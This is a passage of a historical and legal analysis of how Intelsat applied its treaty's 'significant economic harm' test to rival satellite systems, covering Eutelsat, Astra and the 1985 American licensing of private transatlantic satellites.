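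In October 1985 the Assembly made cumulative effect a formal part of the procedure. Intelsat already had a rough yardstick from a 1984 study. Harm was probably not significant if, over a planning period of five to ten years, one system diverted less than 5 per cent of revenue and all systems together diverted less than 10 per cent. In 1987 the Director General put the total for all systems approved so far at 3.6 per cent, about thirteen times the figure for Arabsat. Astra, a Luxembourg television satellite then under review, would add 3.1 per cent and bring the total to 6.7 per cent, which was within both limits.

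Adding up the losses can also be unfair. Suppose that three identical systems would each divert 4 per cent. The first two pass, but the third fails because it takes the total to 12 per cent, although it does no more damage than the others. Members would have a reason to apply early, and countries that could not yet afford a satellite would find the allowance used up. Intelsat could have set a ceiling and divided it among the members in advance. The Director General's 1984 proposal mentioned a cap on diversion, but the Board considered the proposal in June 1985 and did not adopt it. In 1990 the Board admitted that cumulative effect was extremely difficult to apply to individual cases.

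### Hinchman's seven criteria

In 1984 Intelsat commissioned the consultants Walter Hinchman Associates to work out what its past decisions had in common. Hadar reproduces the seven reasons they found. The examples beside each reason here are cases that fit it.

| Reason for finding no significant harm | Example |
|---|---|
| The traffic diverted from Intelsat was small or negligible | Arabsat, Algeria |
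| The traffic would otherwise have gone over land lines | Arabsat |
| Intelsat's service would have cost so much that the traffic would never have used it | Palapa |
| Intelsat lacked the capacity, coverage, frequencies or power for a comparable service | Bermuda |
| The cross-border traffic was incidental to service within one country | Corporate networks between the United States and Canada |
| The area was a natural fringe of the one that a domestic satellite served | Bermuda |
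| The countries had economic or cultural ties and had grouped together for telecommunications before | Arabsat |

Only the first of these concerns the size of the loss. The other six are reasons to think that the traffic was never really Intelsat's or that the users had a good excuse. After a decade of decisions, Intelsat had said a lot about which traffic counted but very little about how much of it was "significant".

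Close ties between countries are one of the seven reasons, yet in 1982 the Director General had refused to relax the test for the United States and Canada on that ground. Hadar also objects that each of the reasons could let a large amount of traffic leave. For instance, a lack of suitable capacity is a good reason to allow a competitor in Bermuda, where demand was tiny, but it would also be a good reason to allow one in a big new market that Intelsat had been slow to enter.

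Hinchman did not offer a replacement. The consultants wrote that they could not suggest a definite threshold that would protect Intelsat in every situation. Hadar sees the same dilemma. If Intelsat read the clause broadly, such as by counting every past loss against each new applicant, members would lose their treaty right to separate systems, while a narrow reading would allow almost any separate system.

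### Time limits and conditions

The Assembly set an end date for each of these early approvals. Arabsat's ran to 1990 and Bermuda's to 1987. In 1985 it approved more American and Canadian satellites for cross-border service until 1989. Some approvals also had conditions. Arabsat needed a new coordination if its technical design or the scope of its services changed materially, and the United States and Canada had to keep trunk telephone traffic off their domestic satellites.

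The time limit had a sensible purpose. Schwartz notes that it let Intelsat accept a service it could not yet match while protecting its long-term interest. If Intelsat later developed a competing service, it could reconsider.

In 1987 the United States and Canada asked to add eight more American satellites. By then Intelsat had a satellite that covered the United States and much of Canada, and it sold the same kinds of business service as the domestic systems. The Board also worried that an indiscriminate increase in satellites might tempt domestic operators to sell international television. It still found no significant harm, provided that companies only extended their existing networks and used no more than 600 business circuits in all. That ceiling was generous, since 600 circuits counted at both ends are 1,200 half circuits, more than twice what Intelsat expected to lose to Arabsat.

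Marisat's approval was likewise extended, first in 1976 and then for Inmarsat's use in 1982. The United States complained in 1987 that consultations on extending earlier approvals often produced "fairly insubstantial changes" in the terms. It had a motive to say so, since it wanted a quicker procedure, but the Assembly seems to have agreed. In 1989 the Assembly let the Board extend an approval on its own if only the dates had changed.

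Intelsat had practical reasons for this leniency. By the time an approval expired, the owner had paid for the satellite and customers had pointed their dishes at it. A refusal would have cut off a working service, and the member could lawfully have ignored the refusal. The limits may have had more influence before an application reached Intelsat. The United States and Canada made their promise about trunk calls to win approval, though they probably gave up little, since they already had high-capacity land lines for that traffic. American companies had to satisfy Buckley's tests before their government would begin a consultation. Some members may also have dropped plans that they expected Intelsat to reject, which the list of approvals would not show.

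## Eutelsat's European satellites

Eutelsat, the European Telecommunications Satellite Organization, operated satellites for telephone calls, data and television within Western Europe. Seventeen telecommunications bodies set it up provisionally in 1977. By 1982 it had twenty member states, all of which also belonged to Intelsat, so the states that owned the European satellites also helped judge them. Judging the satellite plan was harder because it kept growing after Intelsat had approved it.

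### Why Europe wanted its own satellites

In *The European Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, Eutelsat's Secretary General, Andrea Caruso, contrasted the organization with satellite systems built for places with poor telephone links or none. Western Europe already had a dense land network. He wrote that Eutelsat was meant to meet particular European needs and to help the aerospace industry develop technology that could compete on the world market.

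The industrial aim predated Eutelsat. According to a European Space Agency (ESA) history, Europeans in the late 1960s were asking how their aerospace and electronics firms could compete with American and Japanese ones. Schwartz notes that the European aerospace industry's association proposed limiting Intelsat to links between regional systems. That would have left all satellite traffic within Europe to European satellites.

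Courteix (1984), in *EUTELSAT*, traces the project to a meeting of telecommunications ministers in April 1970, who wanted satellites to supplement the land network. The eventual plan was for the satellites to carry about a third of the public traffic between European stations more than 800 kilometres apart, and to relay programmes between broadcasters. In May 1979 ESA agreed to supply five satellites over ten years in return for fixed annual payments from the telephone administrations, so ESA's member states carried the risk of overruns in building and launching them.

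France and Britain each financed 16.4 per cent of Eutelsat's part of the cost, Italy 11.48 per cent and West Germany 10.82 per cent. The other sixteen members shared the remaining 45 per cent. When bids for a contract were comparable, Eutelsat's permanent rules favoured European manufacturers.

### The approval of 1979

The Board of Governors first examined the European plan in March 1979. According to Hadar, it accepted that nearly all the telephone, telex and data traffic would otherwise have gone over land lines. It also noted that the system depended on a subsidy. The Board counted only the television traffic as a loss, of about $0.5 million in 1983. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the yearly revenue that Intelsat forecast when it reviewed Arabsat. In April the Assembly of Parties, meeting in Manila, found no significant economic harm.

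A subsidy counted in the applicants' favour, even though it can let a competitor undercut everyone else, because the Board asked where the traffic would have gone without the new system. For example, if a circuit between London and Rome cost $100 by land and $130 by satellite, no satellite operator could win that traffic without help. A $40 subsidy would let Eutelsat take the traffic from the land network without taking any from Intelsat.

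The argument holds only while satellites are more expensive. If the cost of the satellite circuit falls to $90, Eutelsat no longer needs the subsidy, and Intelsat might have won the traffic itself. The 1979 finding therefore rested partly on the expectation that Eutelsat would not cover its costs, although the approval covered operations from 1983 to 1993.

### From a spare satellite to a business network

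In June 1980 the French Signatory, which acted for Eutelsat, asked Intelsat to approve a second satellite. It would be a spare in orbit, carrying traffic only if the first one failed. Intelsat approved the satellite as a spare because it would take no additional traffic.

The French Signatory described a larger plan in letters of November 1981 and May 1982. Eutelsat now wanted to use up to six of the spare satellite's idle transponders for television. A transponder is satellite equipment that receives one band of frequencies, amplifies it and sends it back down. Customers would have to give up these transponders if the main satellite failed. Eutelsat also wanted to add two transponders to its satellites, and to rent part of France's Telecom 1 satellites, for business services such as data transmission and video conferences. It also planned to use satellite capacity to restore telephone circuits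 when land lines broke down.

Eutelsat had a strong incentive to sell capacity it had to pay for anyway. The French Signatory argued that the television traffic would be small and would not go to Intelsat even if Eutelsat left its spare capacity unused.

Intelsat's Director General was not persuaded. He wrote that the plan seemed to mark "a major change" from the 1979 description. Eutelsat now expected to be viable without carrying traffic that would use a satellite only if subsidized. He thought that if Eutelsat took the international services within Europe, the market left to Intelsat would be considerably smaller.

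The Director General also had doubts about how many satellites Eutelsat intended to use. He had learned from public reports that five were on order and that Eutelsat was negotiating to have three in orbit, two of them in service. The French Signatory had told him that the additional satellites were replacements for the first two. He had reason to be wary, because in September 1984 Eutelsat approved the launch of a third satellite to add capacity for television and business services.

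The Director General considered two possible reasons for finding that the expansion "would not cause significant economic harm", and concluded that they were insufficient. One was that the traffic did not appear in Intelsat's forecasts. Signatories supplied figures for those forecasts, so a European administration that planned to use Eutelsat could leave the traffic out. The other was that Intelsat would not have suitable satellites until somewhat later.

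Hadar infers that he thought it would cause such harm, although he only declined to say that it wouldn't. Even so, the applicant had the burden of proof, so his doubts alone should have prevented a favourable finding if Intelsat had followed its own rule.

### The approval of 1982

Accounts differ on what the Board did next. Courteix writes that in September 1982 the Board surprised the Europeans by warning of possible economic injury, and that it would accept the expansion only until 1988. Hadar cites a Board report of 1 October that advised the Assembly to expect no significant harm. The Board may have changed its mind, or it may have meant that there would be no significant harm before 1988. The second explanation fits the Board's reasoning better.

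The Assembly met from 4 to 8 October and approved the plan. It required a new coordination by the end of 1988 to determine whether the business services were harming Intelsat by then.

On business services, the Board reasoned that Intelsat was still deciding what to offer and would need about five years to provide suitable satellites. Courteix confirms that Intelsat had not yet invested in such services and had no plans to use the relevant frequencies. The Board's reasoning resembles that in the Marisat case. It is a fair reason to let customers have a service sooner, but it doesn't show that Intelsat would lose nothing, because a company that installed Eutelsat's equipment in 1983 might not switch in 1988. The Director General had already rejected the argument that a short delay proved there was no harm.

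The Board said that Intelsat's satellites would not carry the television traffic, that demand for regional television would be small, and that Eutelsat's service would be marginal or temporary because Europe was about to build direct broadcasting satellites. These powerful satellites would transmit straight to small dishes on people's homes.

This forecast proved wrong. Hirsch (1984), in *The Doldrums of Europe's TV Landscape*, reports that an official French investigation had by then judged the high-powered satellites out of date. Receivers had improved so much that cheaper, less powerful satellites could serve both cable networks and homes. Eutelsat's satellites were already in demand for feeding cable networks. Hirsch worked for a company planning a private, less powerful satellite, so he had a motive to disparage the high-powered ones, but Eutelsat's decision to launch a third satellite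 supports the same conclusion. In fairness to the Board, several European governments had made the same mistake and were spending far more on it.

### Applicants with votes

Hadar attributes the favourable finding to strong pressure from the European states and to the lack of clear guidance on what counted as significant harm. The Europeans could not have imposed it alone. According to Courteix, seventy-five states attended the Assembly, nineteen of them Eutelsat members. If all seventy-five voted, a favourable finding needed fifty votes, so the Europeans needed at least thirty-one from other states. They needed twenty-six votes to block an unfavourable finding, only seven more than their own.

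Many of the other states had an interest in a lenient test. Sixteen Arab states took part in Arabsat, five Asian states shared Palapa, and the United States and Canada had their own request under review that autumn. A strict ruling against Europe would have set an awkward precedent for all of them. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and Courteix was surprised that states with regional systems accepted the 1988 condition, which could later be used against their own satellites.

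The owners of a regional system also have a financial reason to favour it, even when they own part of the global one. Suppose Eutelsat's members together hold 30 per cent of Intelsat and move $10 million of annual business to European satellites they have already paid for. The costs of both systems hardly change. When the money went to Intelsat, the Europeans got about $3 million of it back as owners. Now they keep all $10 million, and Intelsat's other members lose the $7 million that helped pay for the shared satellites. The Europeans gain even if a single system would be cheaper for the membership as a whole.

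Owning part of Intelsat therefore did little to ensure that a member would judge its own competing system impartially. The Director General had no stake in Eutelsat and was harder to satisfy, but he wasn't neutral either, because he ran Intelsat and benefited from its growth.

### The 1988 deadline and later Eutelsat satellites

Courteix considered the deadline a serious threat to Eutelsat. Investors needed seven to ten years to recover the cost of a satellite system, and the deadline would come barely five years after the business network opened. She thought Intelsat was stretching the meaning of Article XIV to protect a monopoly. But since the finding was only a recommendation, she predicted that Europeans would keep sending intercontinental traffic through Intelsat and use Eutelsat within Europe.

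The deadline turned out to matter little, because in 1987 the Assembly extended its approval of the first-generation Eutelsat satellites to the end of 1992. By then Intelsat had begun selling its own business services, at least in North America, which weakened the argument that it was not ready.

Later requests were narrower. In 1988 the Board considered television programmes that Eutelsat members distributed to their domestic cable networks but that viewers in neighbouring countries could also receive. It accepted this reception as incidental if the programmes were meant for domestic audiences and not tailored to viewers abroad. The test was the programme's intended audience, although the satellite signal and any loss to Intelsat could be the same whether or not a programme was aimed abroad. In November 1989 the Director General decided that moving international services between two Eutelsat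 satellites was not a material change and needed no new coordination. Morocco obtained approval to use the system at about the same time.

### Eutelsat's own harm clause and Astra

While Europeans were asking Intelsat for leniency, they wrote a similar test into the permanent convention of Eutelsat. The conference that adopted the convention ended in Paris on 14 May 1982. Its host, France, had led the demand for regional systems when Intelsat's treaty was drafted. Three days after the conference ended, the French Signatory sent Intelsat its second letter about the expansion.

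Under Article XVI of the convention, any member that planned to use other satellites for international public services within Eutelsat's area had to submit its plans first. Eutelsat's Board of Signatories would establish whether "any significant economic harm" was likely, and the Assembly would then give its views within six months. Like the Intelsat treaty, the convention did not define "significant". The clause exempted Intelsat's satellites, so Intelsat did not have to consult Eutelsat about new ones, even though Eutelsat had to consult Intelsat.

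In 1983 Luxembourg's government backed Coronet, a private satellite that would carry up to sixteen television channels across Western Europe but no telephone or data traffic. Eutelsat called the planned system GDL, for Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and the project later went ahead as Astra.

According to Hirsch, Coronet's director of public and government relations, Eutelsat's leaders were already using the language of significant economic harm while the organization still worked under its interim agreement. From November 1983 they maintained that any new system for international public services in Europe was bound to cause such harm, because Eutelsat was only starting up and the market was too small for two systems. They classed television distribution as a public service, so the test applied to Coronet. In May 1984 the Assembly urged Eutelsat's Signatories to make no arrangements that might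 lead to a new system.

The Secretary General wanted a stronger resolution that would have treated Luxembourg's satellite like the private competitors then threatening Intelsat over the Atlantic, but the Assembly did not adopt it. Hirsch suggests that some larger countries had realized that a strict rule could obstruct their own national satellites. In both organizations, then, the chief executive took a harder line than member states with interests in other satellites. By November 1984, Eutelsat had issued only warnings.

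Intelsat reached a different conclusion when it reviewed Astra in 1987. Its Director General rejected the applicants' argument that much of the traffic would not exist without the new satellite, and counted all the international traffic as diverted. The estimated loss was therefore 3.1 per cent of Intelsat's total revenue but 26.6 per cent of its television revenue, and he still found no significant harm.

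These two percentages imply that television supplied about 12 per cent of Intelsat's expected revenue. A competitor could therefore have taken more than two-fifths of the television business before reaching the rough limit for one system of 5 per cent of total revenue. Eutelsat was smaller and newer, and television was one of the main services it hoped to sell, so the same satellite could have hurt it much more. That may justify some of the difference between the two positions, but not Eutelsat's claim that any competitor would cause significant harm.

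Eutelsat's members did not stay united against Astra. Britain, one of Eutelsat's two largest investors, joined Luxembourg in taking the project to Intelsat, and Switzerland obtained approval to receive Astra's programmes in 1989. The market also proved larger than Eutelsat had said. The number of transponders over Europe grew more than sixfold between 1987 and 1992. *La Télévision par satellite*, published by La Documentation française, later described Astra as the European market leader.

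European competition law then put pressure on the clause. In its Green Paper *Towards Europe-wide systems and services* (November 1990), the European Commission argued that parts of the satellite organizations' founding texts, including Eutelsat's, conflicted with Community competition rules. In May 1999 Eutelsat's Assembly amended Article XVI and most of the rest of the convention, according to a bill submitted to Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés (2001). Eutelsat was by then preparing to transfer its satellites to a private company.

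## The United States decides to license private competitors, 1983–1985

None of the systems that Intelsat had approved by the end of 1982 took much of its traffic, and its busiest route, across the Atlantic, still had no rival satellite. On 11 March 1983, Orion Satellite Corporation asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch one, and four more American companies applied over the next fifteen months. The American government, which had once wanted the treaty to forbid competing systems, now had to decide whether to license American ones.

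### Five applicants

Cowhey and Aronson report in *The Great Satellite Shootout* (1985) that Orion had no satellites and no known customers. Its two founders were a former commission attorney and a former congressional aide. A satellite system would cost about $250 million, and outsiders could not tell whether Orion had the money. It planned to sell or lease transponders to multinational companies, which would use them for traffic among their own offices.

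The filing dates in this table come from the commission's 1985 order, which JAXA excerpts.

| Applicant | Filed | Main route | What it wanted to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 11 March 1983 | United States to Western Europe | Transponders for large companies' internal data and video |
| International Satellite Inc. (ISI) | 12 August 1983 | United States to Western Europe | Sound and television distribution, high-speed data |
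| RCA American Communications (RCA Americom) | 13 February 1984 | United States to Western Europe | Six transponders on a satellite planned for domestic use |
| Cygnus | 7 March 1984 | United States to Western Europe and the Caribbean | Transponders, on terms like Orion's |
| Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat) | 31 May 1984 | United States to Latin America | Television, sound and service within Latin American countries |

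RCA Americom was the only established satellite operator among the five. A sixth company, Financial Satellite Corporation, applied in May 1985, after the commission had begun its inquiry into the others.

Roughly half of Intelsat's traffic began or ended in the United States, and about two-thirds of its circuits served the Atlantic region. Cowhey and Aronson thought no foreign system would seriously threaten Intelsat unless it could carry traffic to the United States. If they were right, the American decision mattered more than any other member's.

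The applicants planned to use small, cheap dishes on their customers' own premises. Intelsat's low-power satellites needed large earth stations, which relayed calls through local telephone lines. Intelsat and Orion agreed that these ground facilities accounted for 90 per cent of the cost of a transatlantic call. On a $1.00 call, halving the price of the satellite circuit would save the customer 5 cents, while halving the ground costs would save 45 cents. The applicants could therefore attract customers without undercutting Intelsat's averaged rate by much. But Intelsat could copy the idea, and by 1985 it was marketing a business service that worked with small dishes.

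The applicants also had good political timing. The commission had opened the domestic satellite market to competition in 1970, and in 1982 it let AT&T and the international telex carriers enter each other's markets. Officials who had favoured domestic competition could hardly avoid asking why international service still needed a monopoly.

### Private leases as specialized services

Orion and Cygnus argued that the economic harm test did not apply to them. American law distinguishes a common carrier, which serves anyone who will pay, from a company that sells capacity to chosen customers by private contract. The two companies equated the treaty's "public telecommunications services" with common carriage. They said that their services were specialized because they would sell transponders privately, and that Intelsat therefore needed to examine them only for interference.

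Comsat replied that whether a service was public or specialized depended on how customers used it, not on the terms of sale. Common carriers sold many private lines, and definitions in American law did not bind other members of a treaty. Intelsat pointed to the treaty's own list of public services, which includes leased circuits. In a November 1984 memorandum on Orion and ISI, the State Department's legal adviser also rejected the companies' argument. He thought exempting such systems from the test, whatever harm they did, would go against the treaty's purpose.

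Comsat and the legal adviser seem clearly right. Schwartz notes that Intelsat had also treated the same kinds of service as public when it reviewed Eutelsat's business network in 1982. The American government accepted that it had to consult Intelsat under Article XIV(d), so the applicants needed to show that they would do no significant economic harm.

### How much traffic Intelsat would lose

ISI estimated that it would divert just over 3 per cent of Intelsat's traffic over five to seven years. It expected to earn most of its revenue from television, sound and high-speed data, and it offered to leave AT&T's ordinary telephone traffic alone for several years. RCA Americom and PanAmSat argued that their few transponders could not carry enough traffic to divert much from Intelsat. All the applicants said that cheaper and more flexible service would attract customers who did not yet use satellites.

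ISI expected Intelsat's service to grow by about 16 per cent a year, which would make up for any loss. At that rate, traffic would double in less than five years, and Intelsat would replace a 3 per cent loss in about ten weeks.

Comsat answered that growth had dropped sharply over the previous two years. Customers had also recently used only about half of Intelsat's circuits. New traffic would fill some of that empty capacity, but Intelsat would have preferred to have both new and old traffic.

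Intelsat also said its research had found no unmet demand, and Comsat asked for examples of new customers. Schwartz writes that by 1986 the applicants had not proved that the untapped market existed. Satellite Business Systems, an American company that sold similar services within the United States, had found only a handful of customers at first. Comsat added that the corporations the applicants hoped to serve already generated nearly 60 per cent of international communications revenue. That figure exaggerates the danger, because it presumably includes those companies' calls to customers and suppliers, which a private network between their own offices could not carry.

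Comsat thought the commission should look at what the satellites could carry and consider all the applications together. The five systems would nearly triple the transponder capacity on the transatlantic routes. But Comsat conceded that at most one or two would probably reach orbit. If two did, and each took as much traffic as ISI expected to take, Intelsat would lose a little over 6 per cent of its traffic.

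Intelsat's consultants predicted a much larger effect, with the cost of using its satellites rising by 15 to 36 per cent if it lost its monopoly. If Intelsat's total costs stayed the same, this would mean it had lost 13 to 26 per cent of its traffic, four to nine times ISI's estimate. Both predictions could have been roughly right, because the consultants were predicting the effect of general competition, while ISI was predicting the effect of one satellite.

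Schwartz objects that a percentage of Intelsat's worldwide traffic hides the effect on the routes where the competition would take place. The objection is fair, but if the Atlantic supplied two-thirds of Intelsat's traffic and ISI took all of its 3 per cent there, Intelsat would still lose only 4.5 per cent of its Atlantic traffic. The greater danger was that Intelsat would have to cut its Atlantic prices to keep the rest, which a forecast of diverted traffic does not measure.

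### Reagan's determination and the ban on public-network connection

In April 1983 the Secretaries of State and Commerce asked the commission to wait while a group of government departments studied the applications. The departments agreed fairly easily that competition was desirable. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency wanted only an assurance that defence communications would not suffer. Other members of Intelsat were more concerned, and in October 1983 the Assembly of Parties voted unanimously against Orion's initiative.

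The Commerce and State Departments disagreed about how freely Intelsat should be able to respond to competitors. Intelsat wanted the United States to sponsor an amendment letting it charge different prices for the same service on different routes. Commerce Department officials supported more flexible pricing because they cared more about efficient service than about the success of the new companies. The State Department feared that Intelsat would use other customers' money to undercut Orion. It also thought the existing rules gave Intelsat enough flexibility, since Intelsat could define a new service that only large users qualified for.

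On 28 November 1984, Reagan determined that separate systems "are required in the national interest" (*Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*, 1984). The phrase came from the exception in section 102(d) of the 1962 Act. Reagan promised to consult Intelsat about any system the commission authorized. He told the two Secretaries to give the commission suitable criteria, but set no limits on the systems himself.

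The Secretaries, George Shultz and Malcolm Baldrige, set two conditions in a letter of the same day. Fimea and Mann (1986), in *INTELSAT*, reproduce the version in the commission's order:

- A private system could only sell or lease out capacity long-term, for communications "not interconnected with public-switch message networks", except in an emergency.
- At least one foreign authority had to authorize use of the system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat under Article XIV(d).

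The public switched network is the ordinary telephone and telex network, in which any subscriber can reach any other. Under the first condition, a bank could lease a private satellite circuit between its New York and London offices, but its New York employees could not use the circuit to telephone customers elsewhere in London.

The government explained its policy in February 1985 in *White paper on new international satellite systems*. It estimated that public switched networks supplied over 80 per cent of Intelsat's traffic, according to Schwartz, and expected this traffic to grow by close to 15 per cent a year from 1988 to 2000. Rein and Frank cite the white paper for the claim that the restrictions would protect 90 per cent of Intelsat's revenue. Goodale, in *Deregulation of Int'l Satellite Communications* (1985), put public telephone service at almost 75 per cent of Intelsat's business.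 On these figures, the private companies could compete for about 10 to 25 per cent of Intelsat's business.

The government saw little risk that customized services would do Intelsat significant harm. It thought they could do so if they quickly replaced ordinary telephone service as the main international business, if they earned unusually high profits that Intelsat needed to support its unprofitable services, or if Intelsat could not match the newcomers' prices and services.

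This departed from Buckley's 1981 tests, which let domestic satellites carry international traffic only if it was unsuited to Intelsat. Rein and Frank point out that the government did not try to show in the white paper that Intelsat would not otherwise have carried the new traffic. Instead, it allowed competition for some of Intelsat's traffic and limited how much the competitors could take.

Schwartz considers this the weakest of the American arguments, because neither the treaty nor Intelsat's past decisions divided public services into a protected part and a competitive part. This objection works against any claim that private business services were exempt from the test. It is weaker against the narrower claim that they were subject to the test but would pass because Intelsat's loss would be small. Intelsat had approved Arabsat on similar grounds.

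The compromise also gave the applicants less than it might seem to. Goodale warned that they could win a "pyrrhic victory", because they would be shut out of telephone and telex service and might find few foreign partners. In most countries, the partner they needed was a state telephone monopoly that owned part of Intelsat. Fimea and Mann worried that the second condition let the United States consult a few friendly governments and bypass everyone else. But that condition required consultation under Article XIV(d), a process that ended in the full Assembly.

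### Keeping private circuits off the public network

Large companies' own switchboards, called private branch exchanges, could connect a leased circuit to a local telephone line. In an example from Cowhey and Aronson, a European branch of Chase Manhattan calls the bank's New York office over an Orion circuit. The New York switchboard passes the call to the local telephone network, which delivers it to a customer's factory in Albany. Intelsat loses an ordinary international call, and the satellite operator may never know. Comsat argued that neither the applicants nor the commission could prevent such calls.

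The government admitted that no rule would be "air-tight", but it expected that any leakage large enough to hurt Intelsat would be detectable. Foreign telephone administrations would also help police the ban, because many charged their customers far more than they paid Intelsat and would lose that profit on leaked calls.

In its 1985 order, extracts of which appear on JAXA's site, the commission first had to decide what the ban covered. The white paper's estimates were inconsistent, because the revenue figures included some services that were not switched, while the circuit forecasts seemed to leave out some that were. The commission decided that the ban covered telephone calls, telex, telegraph, teletext, facsimile and switched high-speed data, all of which it classed as switched services. It also forbade indirect connections, so a switchboard operator could not join the circuits by hand,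 and a company could not send data to a computer that stored it and later forwarded it over the public network.

The commission then spread responsibility among everyone involved:

- Satellite operators had to put the ban in every lease, every sale and every agreement with a foreign authority.
- Carriers that resold the capacity could lose their authority to use the satellites if they broke the ban, and their customers could lose service.
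- Companies that attached a switchboard had to set it up to block on-demand connections with the public network. A corporate official had to swear to this in writing.

These rules would probably have deterred a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. James Quello, in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1985), still feared that the private systems would eventually enter the public networks. He supported the order because it strengthened the enforcement provisions and the commission promised to act if violations became significant.

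Even if perfectly enforced, the ban would have protected Intelsat only while most of its business was switched calls from satellites to ordinary telephones. Fimea and Mann thought the ban fragile because companies were moving towards customized services. Only a small minority of office personal computers were networked in 1984, but one consulting firm expected 75 per cent to be by 1989. New fibre-optic cables also threatened Intelsat, because the telephone companies that owned them could use them for the calls that private satellites were barred from carrying. The commission also had no power over traffic between two foreign countries on a foreign satellite.

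### The commission's definition of significant harm

The commission adopted its order on 25 July 1985. It conditionally granted three of the five applications and gave the other two companies thirty days to correct breaches of the international radio rules, according to JAXA. To grant the applications, it had to conclude that Intelsat would not suffer significant economic harm, so it needed its own definition of the term.

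It considered treating harm as significant only if a company could no longer break even and stay in business, but rejected this because it thought Intelsat's members had meant something less severe than a threat to the organization's existence. It also refused to count every dollar Intelsat might have earned as the only satellite system. It chose a threshold between these extremes, based on two rates of return.

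The risk-free rate is what investors can earn without risk, for example on government bonds. The opportunity cost of capital is what they could earn elsewhere at a similar level of risk, and it is normally higher. Intelsat does no worse than other investments if its expected long-run return at least equals the opportunity cost. If its return lies between the two rates, it suffers economic harm that is not significant. If its return is below the risk-free rate, investors would do better to buy bonds. The commission considered this harm significant because Intelsat would then struggle to raise money for new satellites.

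In an example where all the numbers are invented, Intelsat's members have invested $1,000 million, and its operating costs and depreciation come to $350 million a year. The opportunity cost of capital is 12 per cent and the risk-free rate is 8 per cent.

| Expected yearly revenue | Left for investors | Return | Result under the 1985 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $490 million | $140 million | 14% | No harm |
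| $450 million | $100 million | 10% | Harm, but not significant |
| $420 million | $70 million | 7% | Significant harm |

Intelsat reaches the risk-free rate at a revenue of $430 million. If it started at $490 million and its costs did not change, competitors could take $60 million a year, or 12 per cent of its revenue, before the harm became significant. Thirty systems of Arabsat's size would together take only about $39 million. Intelsat's own 1984 study used a stricter rough threshold, under which harm might become significant at a combined loss of 10 per cent.

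The threshold also moves with interest rates. If the risk-free rate rises to 10 per cent, Intelsat needs $450 million to reach it, and the permitted loss falls to $40 million, or 8 per cent. A competitor that took the same traffic each year could therefore pass the test one year and fail it the next because bond yields had changed.

### Whether the threshold left the clause any force

Rein and Frank read the order as requiring a reasonable risk to Intelsat's "very existence" before the commission would worry, but the commission had expressly said that significant harm meant something less. The difference may be small in practice, because an organization that cannot match the return on government bonds will eventually have trouble replacing its satellites. However, a telephone administration that owned part of Intelsat might keep investing at a poor return because it needed the circuits.

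A more serious weakness of the commission's definition is that it does not count higher charges as harm. If competitors reduced Intelsat's revenue from $490 million to $430 million, Intelsat could restore the original figure by charging its remaining customers 14 per cent more, provided they stayed. Its return would go back to 14 per cent, and there would be no harm under the definition. Under the method the Board of Governors had adopted in 1977, the higher charges would have been the main evidence of harm. The treaty required Intelsat to cover its costs through its charges, so it would normally try to raise them if it lost revenue.

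The definition therefore protected Intelsat's investors much better than its users. The commission recognized that the investors and users were mostly the same organizations, but it still compared Intelsat to a regulated private utility. The comparison does not work well for small countries, which had joined Intelsat to get affordable circuits. If the circuits became expensive, a good return on their tiny investments would do little to make up for it.

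Rein and Frank proposed a stricter reading. In their view, harm is significant if Intelsat cannot recover its full costs, if a government stops a member from using it, or if it has to raise rates to replace lost revenue. They also count intense price competition on busy routes and a substantial loss of traffic that leaves satellites emptier. Almost any successful competitor would fail this test. A company that took 1 per cent of Intelsat's traffic might force a small increase in rates, and the test would count even that as significant harm.

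The American threshold was high enough that no single applicant was likely to reach it, especially since the ban barred them all from most of Intelsat's business. The definition may not have affected the result much anyway. The commission said it owed the President's determination "the greatest deference" and should not substantially change the restrictions unless the executive branch reconsidered them. It would have been awkward for the commission to accept the President's policy and then find that the policy broke the treaty.

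Article XIV(d) still affected the terms on which the companies could compete. The commission concluded that some restrictions were necessary to avoid significant harm, and commenters largely agreed. The treaty gave the United States one reason to ban private satellites from telephone service, and foreign policy was another. Most of the protection the article gave Intelsat now depended on that ban, which the United States later lifted.

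In 1985 Representative Don Bonker proposed making Intelsat's findings binding on the United States, but the House removed this provision before passing the bill in May. If the President went ahead despite an unfavourable finding, the enacted text, which IPMall reproduces in part, required the Secretary of State to give Congress the President's foreign policy reasons and a plan to limit the damage to Intelsat. Sixty days later the Secretary would tell the commission whether the United States had met its treaty obligations. An unfavourable finding would therefore have caused delay and embarrassment, but the government could still have disregarded it.

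### The Director General's five questions

While the American government worked out its policy, Colino, the Director General, wanted the Board to adopt fuller criteria. The commission's order summarizes his August 1984 proposal as five questions for each separate system:

1. Are its services international public services? If not, the economic review ends.
2. Could Intelsat provide them? If so, would the system prejudice direct links through Intelsat?
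3. Would all users still be able to reach one another efficiently and at reasonable cost, including the cost of ground equipment?
4. How much harm would it do, judging by the traffic diverted, a ceiling on diversion, and the effect on Intelsat's plans for filling and launching satellites?
5. Are there special circumstances, such as service across a border or over a short distance?

The fifth question would have helped the regional systems that Intelsat had already approved. Satellites have their greatest cost advantage on long routes, so Colino presumed that a system covering 1,500 kilometres or less had a purpose other than competing with Intelsat. This presumption would apply to a link between London and Paris but not to one between London and New York, about 5,500 kilometres apart.

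Orion would have had difficulty meeting the other four. Its leased circuits were public services, Intelsat was starting to sell something similar, and Colino counted services that Intelsat could provide as well as those it already did. Orion's private network was also never meant to let all users reach one another. Under the commission's definition, by contrast, all that mattered was whether Intelsat as a whole could still earn an adequate return. A competitor could take an entire line of business from Intelsat and still pass that test if the rest of Intelsat stayed profitable.

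The applicants disliked Colino's proposal, and so did the American government, which objected to fixed numerical rules. The Board failed to agree on new criteria in December 1984, and Goodale reports that the United States tried to block further discussion. In June 1985 the Board considered Colino's proposal again but did not adopt it. The next month the American commission adopted its own numerical threshold.

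## PanAmSat enters the market

In June 1988, four years after applying to the Federal Communications Commission, PanAmSat became the first of the American applicants to put its own satellite into orbit. To sell service in a member country, it needed a favourable finding from Intelsat under Article XIV(d) and the country's permission, which usually depended on the national telephone monopoly.

### One partner country and a cheap satellite

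The commission required PanAmSat to find a foreign partner, and Intelsat had a similar requirement. According to Hadar, the Assembly of Parties stated in October 1985 that nobody could submit a private system for consultation until another member had authorized it and foreign telecommunications bodies had signed operating agreements. A company without a foreign partner therefore could not find out whether Intelsat considered its satellite harmful.

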